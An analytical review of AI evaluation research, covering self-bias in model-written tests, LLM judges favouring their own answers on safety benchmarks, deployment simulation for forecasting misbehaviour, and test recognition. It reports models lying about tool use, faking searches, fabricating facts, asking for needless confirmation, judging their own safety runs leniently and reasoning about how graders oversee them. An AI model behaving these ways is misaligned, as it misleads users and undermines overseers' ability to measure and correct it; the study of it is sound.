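| Model | Own family's tasks | Other tasks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 |
| glm-5.1 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 |
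| claude-haiku-4.5 | 23.3% | 41.8% | -18.5 |
| minimax-m3 | 24.0% | 43.0% | -19.0 |

The published percentages imply about 114 own-family tasks for glm-5.1 and 46 for gpt-5.4-mini. Their advantages are roughly five and four standard errors from zero, too far to be explained by chance. The two negative differences come from 30 tasks or fewer and are only a little over two standard errors from zero, which isn't surprising among 17 comparisons.

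Still, the two large advantages may not be self-bias. The comparison is between a model's scores on different sets of tasks, and it doesn't adjust for difficulty as Yuan and colleagues did. If the GLM family happened to write easy tasks, every model would score higher on them.

Even fully automatic scoring may also favour a target that works like the test's generator. To keep conditions equal, the software replays responses from the recorded run, and a target that takes a route outside the recording gets an error. A target that works like the model in the recording is less likely to fail this way. When people reviewed one strong model's results, they would have passed about half of the runs that the software had failed.

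Kamiński and colleagues recalculated the ranking after excluding from each model's score the tasks generated by its own family. The new ranking correlated at 0.997 with the original, but glm-5.1 fell from second place to third as its score dropped from 50.3% to 46.4%. If GLM's tasks were easy for every model, this correction is unfair to glm-5.1, because it removes those tasks from glm-5.1's score but not from its rivals' scores.

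These studies support the wrong-label explanation for tests with factual answers, but they differ in too many ways to prove it on their own. The strongest evidence is still the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, which kept the questions the same and changed only the answer key. An outside check doesn't remove all self-bias, since Xu and colleagues found some from writing the test alone, even when an independent metric did the scoring.

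### Alignment items without an answer key

Alignment questionnaires often have an answer key, because someone must decide which option counts as aligned. If a model regards an evasive reply as honest, it may label that reply "honest" when it writes the item and choose it when it takes the test. A model can repeat a mistake in mathematics the same way, but here no program can look up the right label, and people may disagree about it.

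In open-ended scenarios, a judge replaces the answer key. A tester can at least assign the grading to a different model, or to several. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) used a panel of models, and letting models help judge their own runs would have changed only 6 of 318 verdicts and no rankings.

Separating the roles doesn't help with the choice of topic. A model that doesn't recognise some form of manipulation is unlikely to write items about it and is also more likely to engage in it. Its test will make it look better than it is, even if every label is right and the judge is perfect. Topic had a small effect in mathematics, but the task description and list of subjects had already fixed most of what a test had to cover. Alignment testers often leave much more of the choice of topic to the generator.

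Self-bias could also go in the other direction. A model that can write a persuasive harmful request may recognise similar requests more easily, or it may write requests that are likely to persuade a model like itself.

A related experiment found little sign of a family effect in either direction. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), six models generated conversations, and each model judged whether conversations from all six came from a test or from real use. The identity of the generator explained 11% of the variation in the scores. But judges gave almost the same average score to conversations from their own family (0.498) as to those from other families (0.521), so the generator's effect was mostly common to all the judges. These scores measure what a model recognises, so they are only indirect evidence of how it behaves.

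Like Kamiński and colleagues, alignment testers can recalculate each model's score without items from its own family, provided they have recorded which model wrote each item. They should also compare how the other models did on those items, so that they don't mistake easy items for self-bias. Neither check can reveal harms that none of the generating models wrote items about, so testers also need items written by people.

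## Do models grade their own answers too favourably?

Some models grade their own answers too favourably, but others grade them lower than equally good answers from elsewhere. Some of the apparent favouritism in early studies arose because the judges had written better answers or were guessing. Checks on two safety benchmarks found that favouritism barely affected how the models compared.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than they deserve. It can occur on a test that people wrote, so it is separate from the advantage of having generated the test. It is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may really be better. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of answers, each containing one of its own and one from another model, and picks its own 70 times. If its answer is better in exactly those 70 pairs, every verdict is correct. If its answer is better in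 only 50, at least 20 verdicts wrongly favour it. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge. They have used human scores, pairs of equally good answers, other models' verdicts, and tasks with answers that software can check.

### Human scores as a control

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then score all 5,364 answers. Three trained people also scored each answer. The researchers fitted a statistical model, which in simplified form is:

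judge's score = judge's general leniency + β × human score + γ if the answer is the judge's own + λ if it comes from another model in the judge's family

Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and γ is its self-preference. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and general leniency is zero. If people score an answer at 0.5, the judge gives it 0.40 when another model wrote it and 0.65 when the judge wrote it.

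The estimate of γ was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. The effects were small, but so were the gaps between models, because most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. A self-preference of about 0.02 could therefore matter when comparing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The human scores are a noisy control. Chance-corrected agreement between raters was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect, partly because most answers received similar high scores. The regression therefore removes only part of the real difference in quality, and the rest can end up in γ. That would make strong models look self-preferring and weak ones self-critical, which is roughly the pattern here. The estimates changed little when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from other model families, and they shrank only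 slightly when the two weakest models were excluded. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but I wouldn't rely on the exact sizes of the estimates.

### Pairs of equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared each judge's answers only with answers of about the same quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

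Each judge saw each pair of answers once in each order, and its choice of its own answer counted only if it made that choice both times. Yang and colleagues then subtracted a baseline. To measure it, they took pairs that other models had written, designated one answer in each pair in advance, and counted how often that answer won both times.

| Judge | Own answer wins twice | Designated answer wins twice | Self-preference (points) |
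|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | -22.9 |

Of the 20 judges, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three did neither. One of those three, Llama 3.2 3B, hardly ever chose the designated answer in both orders, regardless of its source. It was probably choosing by position, so its score of zero is not evidence of fairness.

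The baseline can't remove a judge's general style preferences, although that is its purpose. If a judge favours long answers, the designated answer will be the longer one about as often as the shorter one, so the preference cancels out of the baseline. But it still affects the judge's verdicts on its own answers if those are usually long. Subtracting the baseline therefore corrects for how consistently a judge decides, and LongCat's 30.7 points could still come from a general preference for the style in which it writes.

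The pairs were also only roughly equal. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed between two "equal" answers. In a human check on deliberately difficult cases, experts agreed 79.8% of the time with the automatic labelling of pairs as equal or unequal. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrated Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, Claude would have been right to choose its rivals' answers. The safest conclusion is that some judges view their own answers more favourably than these two scorers did, and others less favourably.

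### When the judge's answer is wrong

Software can check answers to a mathematics problem, so when a model judges its own wrong answer to be better than a rival's correct one, we can tell that it made a mistake. But the mistake may not come from favouring its own work, because a model that couldn't solve the problem may also be unable to tell which solution is correct, and might choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

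In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They kept the correct answer the same.

self-preference = chance of voting for its own wrong answer − chance of voting for another model's wrong answer

They applied this control to four earlier experiments. These are some of the results for a reading test, QuALITY, and for AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts on which a panel of other models decided which answer was worse:

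| Judge | Test | Votes for own worse answer | Self-preference after the control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY | 33.5% | -7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | QuALITY | 35.3% | +6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers a third of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers even more often. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant after the control. Roytburg and colleagues also attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the judges' uncertainty, but in their abstract they give the same percentage for a different quantity, so the 51% figure is more reliable.

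Even the remaining effect may have a cause other than favouritism towards an author. Models tend to repeat their mistakes, so a judge may accept an answer that matches its own earlier wrong answer, whoever wrote it, but reject a different wrong answer. A stricter control would compare wrong answers from different authors that contain the same mistake.

### Eight judges and one set of medical answers

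Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used other models as the standard. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked on a medical platform. Each model then scored all eight answers on five criteria and ranked them, without being told who had written them. The main measure holds the answer fixed and changes the judge:

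rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked them (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges favoured their own. The bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions, when the models judged conversations with simulated patients.

Ansari and colleagues also calculated a score bias, which makes the same comparison with scores from 0 to 5, and a win rate, which is the share of rivals that a judge ranked below its own answer. The three measures often disagree:

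| Judge | Rank bias (positions) | Score bias (points) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | -0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above those of almost all its rivals, probably because it is a strict marker and was even stricter with the other answers. Comparing a model's scores for its own answers with other judges' scores mixes self-preference with general strictness, while counting how often it ranks its own answers above its rivals' mixes self-preference with answer quality. Qwen 3.5 122B, for example, scored its own answers more generously than the other judges did, but ranked them above those of few rivals because they were weak.

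Rank bias avoids both problems, but its maximum depends on how highly the other judges rank a model's answers. The published figures imply that Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers at 1.04 on average and the other judges ranked them at 2.01. Since no rank is better than 1, Opus's bias could not have exceeded 1.01, and its 0.97 is almost the maximum. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers at 4.7 on average, so its bias could have been as high as 3.7. The table therefore can't show that Opus is the fairer judge.

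The peers' self-preference inflates the average, as in the translation study by Xu and colleagues. A judge that moves its own answer up by b positions moves the other seven down by b in total, or b/7 each on average. The measured bias is then b + b/7, so an average of 1.22 corresponds to a real shift of 1.07 positions.

Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is still unclear whether that shift is an error. A model that favours answers citing sources will probably cite sources in its own answers and then rank them highly. If doctors also favour such answers, that model's ranking is better than its peers'. The study firmly establishes that models rank their own answers higher than other models do, but it does not show that they rank them too high.

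### Recognition, familiarity and labels

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed early on that models favour their own text because they recognise it. Testing three models on summaries of news stories, they found that models better at recognising their own text showed stronger self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed familiarity instead in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). They found that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference.

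*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared judges' own outputs with others in the same quarter of the perplexity range. If familiarity were the whole explanation, self-preference should disappear among these similarly predictable texts. In the most predictable quarter, the self-preference ratio, where values above 1 favour the judge, was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health conversations. Familiarity therefore can't account for the programming result, though it might account for most of the health one.

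The same researchers found stronger self-preference for outputs that the judge identified as its own. That fits the recognition theory, but a judge may instead guess that an answer is its own because it likes it. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that how accurately a model recognises its own text depends on how the task is presented.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 of 200 ready-made story ingredients, repeated this 30 times, and then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. The selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified which of the ten models had made them 50.7% of the time. But after adjustment for selection quality and judge strictness, eight of the judges scored their own selections only 0.003 points higher on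 average.

With all ten judges, the figure was 0.181. The two extra judges gave similar scores to almost everything. A judge like that can look self-preferring if its own selections are weak, because it doesn't mark them down as other judges do. Individual judges also differed widely, so an average near zero doesn't mean each one was fair.

Chae and colleagues then told judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either their own or another language model's. The judges' own selections averaged 4.92 with the "own" label and 4.50 with the "other" label. Selections by other models averaged 4.91 and 4.48. The "own" label thus raised scores by about 0.4 points whichever model had made the selection, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it.

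By contrast, when Ansari and colleagues showed the name of the model that had written each medical answer, average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on the same 200 questions. A name such as "GPT-5.6 Terra" may have less effect than the words "your own" because a model can't always identify its own version name, and because the named model's reputation may also affect the ranking. Hiding the names would leave most of the bias that Ansari and colleagues measured.

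### A taste that models share

A judge can favour model-written text without especially favouring its own. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by one of the five models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to see whether the models favoured their own writing more than other models' writing.

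Every model strongly preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. The own-model premium is how much more often a model's text was chosen when that model was choosing, after adjusting for the general appeal of each writer's text and each chooser's liking for model-written text. It was 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from -0.8 to 4.6. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point premium, so it rules out a large effect but not a small one. None of the five models came out after 2024.

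This result is compatible with the medical one. Laurito's models always chose between a person's text and a model's, never between two models' texts. In the medical study, all the competing texts came from models, so any shared preference for model-written text cancels out, leaving only the differences between the judges' preferences.

For a tester, a preference for model-written text that judges share may be a harder problem than each judge's preference for its own answers. Excluding judges from grading their own answers doesn't remove the shared preference, and neither does using a panel of judges from several companies if they all share it. Only human verdicts or an objective check can reveal it.

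Writing style also explains part of the narrower preference. Żatuchin cites a 2025 experiment in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

### Related models and preference leakage

Models from one company often share training data and methods, so a judge may also favour answers from that company's other models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found this family bias in the Claude and GPT judges but not in the Llama or Mistral ones. Two studies that Żatuchin reviews measured the bias without letting judges grade their own answers. One found an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points across four families of open models. The other used doctors' verdicts as its standard and found an advantage of 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 within the Gemma family.

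In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did. The researchers caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, but half of the rankings in it are of the other family member's answer. Assuming that both published averages weight the judges equally, they imply that a judge placed its own answer about 1.4 positions higher than judges from other families did, and its relative's about 1.2 positions higher. Barring a model from judging itself would therefore leave much of the bias if its relative stayed on the panel.

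Preference leakage can occur even when the judge and the target come from different companies. Suppose a developer trains a small model on answers that GPT-4o wrote, then uses GPT-4o to judge it against a rival. The small model has learned some of GPT-4o's habits, and the judge may reward them. Li, Sun and colleagues named the problem in *Preference Leakage* (2026). According to Żatuchin's review, they found that judges favoured both models trained on the judges' answers and models from the same family. A tester can avoid family bias by checking who made each model, but can detect training on a judge's answers only if developers disclose which models produced their training data.

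### Verdicts on safety

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to 500 prompts that involve risks to children, such as a request for help with gaining a child's trust. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged the responses, including their own. The odds that a judge would call a response unacceptable were about 30% lower when the response was its own, after adjustment for each judge's strictness and each tested model's overall behaviour. For example, a response with a 30% chance of failing under another judge would have about a 23% chance of failing when judged by the model that wrote it.

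This leniency is noticeable, but the gaps between most models were larger. GPT-5.4 failed on 58.0% of prompts and Claude Opus 4.6 on 7.0%, while Kimi K2, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed on between 31.9% and 33.6%. The five models kept the same order after the adjustment, but the comparison changed when Gemini was the only judge.

Opus's score makes up 70% of the final score, GPT-5.4's 25% and Gemini's 5%. The scale runs from 1 (best) to 5, and a response fails at 1.7 or higher, so a 2 from Opus is enough to fail a response even if both other judges give it a 1. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose these weights because they agreed best with human verdicts, but the weights also meant that Opus largely graded its own responses. When they recalculated the results without Opus as a judge, its failure rate remained relatively low.

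*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* tests whether agents break rules to meet a performance target. The four models that served as judges were also among those tested, so each judge's verdicts on itself were excluded. Including them would have changed six overall verdicts, all from misaligned to safe.

The direction of those changes is weaker evidence of self-preference than it seems. A run counts as misaligned if the judges' median score is at least 3 out of 5. If three outside judges give 0, 3 and 3, the median is 3, but it falls to 1.5 if the target then gives itself a 0. An even split usually counts as safe, so adding a fourth judge can easily overturn a 2–1 finding of misconduct but will seldom overturn a 2–1 finding of safety.

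A better comparison is between each judge's strictness on its own runs and on everyone else's. These figures show how much more often a judge found misconduct than the median of the other three did:

| Judge | Own runs (points) | Other models' runs (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | -3.8 | +3.6 | -7.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | -2.5 | +4.0 | -6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | -5.0 | -1.5 | -3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | -1.5 | +1.5 |

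Grok and GPT-5.5 graded other models more strictly than the other judges did, and their own runs more leniently. Claude's figure is weak evidence either way, because the other judges found no misconduct in its runs for it to excuse. These differences were not tested for significance, and each judge had at most 80 runs of its own.

The ranking was stable because the gaps between the models were wide enough. Including GPT-5.5's verdicts on itself would have lowered its misconduct rate from 21.2% to 17.5%, still above the next model's 16.2%. But self-grading can change whether a model meets a fixed safety limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro found misconduct in 38.8% of its own runs, while the other judges found it in 43.8%, so with a limit of 40% Gemini would pass only on its own verdicts.

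## Do tests drawn from real conversations predict behaviour in use better?

Replaying real conversations with a new model predicts large changes in its misbehaviour better than deliberately difficult prompts do. But it isn't clearly better than assuming the new model will misbehave as often as the last one, and it misses failures too rare to appear in the replayed conversations. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which can check its forecasts against what happened after release.

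### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method with five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, under conditions as close to the live product as possible.
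3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. A grader (GPT-5 Thinking, with fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour) labels each reply. The share it labels as misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels the model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 how to bring down a fever, read the answer and then asked about doses. To forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave, the researchers keep GPT-5.2's first answer, delete its answer about doses and have GPT-5.4 write a new one. A person and an older model therefore both wrote parts of the test item. In real use, GPT-5.4 would have written the first answer too, and the user might then have asked something else.

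The simulation stops after one new reply. In early trials, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

Using one grader throughout makes the comparison fair, but the grader can still be wrong. If it misses a subtle lie in the simulation, it will miss the same lie in real use, and the forecast will still look accurate.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims to have finished a task. It excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

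### Difficult prompts and ordinary ones

OpenAI already tested nine of the categories with what it calls challenging prompts, which are real user prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of misbehaviour in use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

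Real users supplied the prompts in both tests, so this contrast doesn't show whether people write better test items than models do. The main difference is that OpenAI sampled one set randomly from traffic and collected the other from past failures. A new model can get worse on the past failures while getting better overall. GPT-5.1 failed on 4.1% of the challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, but the failure rate in use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

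The 54% also slightly understates how well the challenging prompts predicted changes. The five cases in which only the simulation was right all come from two categories, extremism and violent wrongdoing. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not show a change, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the challenging prompts in seven. One of the extremism changes may also be due to chance, because a fall from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 means a drop from only about four cases to two in samples of some 200,000 conversations.

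Among the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got eight directions right and the challenging prompts nine. Guessing would get seven.

Testers can still use selected prompts to estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use if they know how common each kind of prompt is. Suppose risky conversations make up 1% of traffic, and a model misbehaves in 2% of them and in 0.01% of the rest. A test drawn equally from the two groups gives a misbehaviour rate of about 1%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of traffic gives 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.01%, or about 0.03%, the rate in use. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily in future simulations and correcting for it with this weighting.

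The challenging prompts come with no such weights, so the researchers converted their scores into rates by fitting a line for each category through the results of only three earlier models. The simulation's final forecasts for GPT-5.4, which the researchers settled on before seeing the outcomes, were more accurate than these estimates in eight of nine categories (p = 0.006). The researchers then found an error that had weakened the estimates, and after they corrected it, the simulation was more accurate in only six of nine (p = 0.047). Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the corrected result as a confirmed prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reports results on challenging prompts, with a warning that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

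### Was the simulation better than repeating the old rates?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of the last three releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

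Those figures are weaker evidence for the simulation than they look, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every release. Copying the last model's rates would therefore also give a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying GPT-5.2's rates. The median errors are factors of 1.47 and 1.53 respectively.

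These are some of the individual forecasts, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

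The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, which a forecast that reused the old rate would have missed. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict better than the old rates, but the data didn't support it (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. Their scoring rule measures how surprising the observed counts are under each forecast. It gives most weight to large errors on common misbehaviour, so a few categories decided the result. The gain on lying about tools roughly cancelled the loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

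The simulation was closer than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. Copying old rates works well in categories that change little, but a developer doesn't know before release which ones they will be.

The researchers also made some of their forecasts after GPT-5.4 was already in use. They registered a first set before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April, before looking at the outcomes.

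### What caused the 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit would have caught it before release. They found no other new kind of misalignment in the traffic they studied. However, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21.

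Such an error has two likely sources. The old conversations may differ from the new model's, both in what users ask and in what the earlier replies contain. Or the simulated product may work differently from the real one, for example because its search tool returns different results. To separate these sources, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in conversations from its own deployment. This removed the first source, so any remaining error came from the simulated product.

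That second source caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The older model's replies therefore caused limited error here. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and the error could be larger for a model that users treat very differently.

Misbehaviour rates in use also change over time. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of that.

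Tools are a bigger problem for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Testers can't run an unreleased model on live systems, since it might do the damage they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools, using 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex, the company's programming agent. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code at that point, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A separate model then tried to tell the simulated session from the real one. It picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have the extra help, the figure was 11.6%.

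### Can the model tell it is being tested?

Models can often recognise a test and may behave better when they do. Williams and colleagues measured whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests in three ways. They asked it, in a fresh session, whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. They searched its reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade it.

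| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | almost 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9–76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The simulation is close to real use on all three measures, and the older tests are far from it. GPT-5.2 seems to have identified tests mostly by obvious features of format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests were from users trying out the model or doing school assignments.

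The 26.8% figure is less typical of alignment tests than it appears, because it pools transcripts from 15 datasets on scheming, and more than half come from a single dataset about sabotaging safety research. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 43.7% of the transcripts from that dataset and in none of the transcripts from eight of the others.

More importantly, OpenAI's two main comparisons use different test sets, and none of these older tests is the challenging-prompts set that scored 54% on direction. The challenging prompts came from real users and should contain few signs of a test, so test recognition is a poor explanation for their weaker forecasts. These figures also don't show how much better a model behaves when it recognises a test, which needs separate experiments.

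### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, a set of about a million conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write a new final reply for each of about 100,000 of these conversations. They compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real use.

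The WildChat rates roughly matched the rates in use. In 95% of cases they were within a factor of 11, and the correlation was 0.65. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. Tests with WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

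For each category, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models by their rates on WildChat and by their rates in use. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 over 18 categories, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.00002). A correlation of this size in any single category would mean little, because a random ordering of five models reaches 0.6 or more about one time in six. The average shows that testing on WildChat can detect differences between models, but a tester could easily choose the wrong one of two similar models.

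Errors were much larger for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including lying about tools and promising to work in the background. They put the difference at about 37-fold. But the average error over all the misalignment categories, most of which are in this group, was a factor of 3.6, so the 37-fold figure probably reflects a few very large errors rather than the typical error. The rates in use came from ChatGPT, where agent work is less common than in Codex, so WildChat may predict the behaviour of programming agents even less accurately.

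Much of this is due to the conversations sampled. About two-thirds have only one or two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Few require tools or long stretches of work.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing how sure the model was.

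Testers still need to select which real conversations to use. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded WildChat conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit before sampling, which suits a study of everyday failures but would remove many of the requests that a safety test needs. A newer version of WildChat has 4.8 million conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily activity towards the end of the collection period and discarded everything from September 2024 onwards. A tester who sampled the whole collection at random would partly measure behaviour on automated traffic.

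### Petri and its invented scenarios

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, works in nearly the opposite way. A researcher writes a short seed instruction that describes a situation or behaviour. An auditor model plans a scenario and writes everything the target model sees, including the system message, the user's messages and simulated tool results. If an approach doesn't work, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge scores the finished transcript on traits such as deception and sycophancy.

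Anthropic first ran Petri with 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 seed instructions. Two auditors each used every instruction once on each target, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judges from different companies scored these transcripts.

Deployment simulation is built to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, while Petri's scores can at best rank models. A model's average score for deception depends on how many of Petri's 181 seeds give it a reason to deceive, and Anthropic calls that number largely arbitrary.

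### Why did WildChat and Petri agree?

The two methods produced surprisingly similar rankings, given these differences. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of faults. They compared the results with automated-audit scores for 11 of the same models, taken from a chart in Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026).

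The rank correlation was 0.973, and the methods agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. If there were no ties, the rankings differed only in the position of one model, which moved two places.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Models may have a broad safety trait that affects their behaviour both in everyday chat and when the stakes are high. In that case, a test on ordinary prompts would reveal something about rare disasters. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common, minor failures, such as complying too readily or inventing facts. WildChat picks up those failures too, so the rankings would match even if neither revealed much about severe misconduct.

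The second explanation fits more easily with how Petri's averages work. In Anthropic's first results, Claude Opus 3 had one of the two worst scores for sycophancy but wasn't among the four worst for misaligned behaviour overall. A single ranking therefore may not show how a model compares on a particular trait. A better test of the first explanation would be to rank the 11 models separately on each of Petri's most serious behaviours and compare each ranking with WildChat's.

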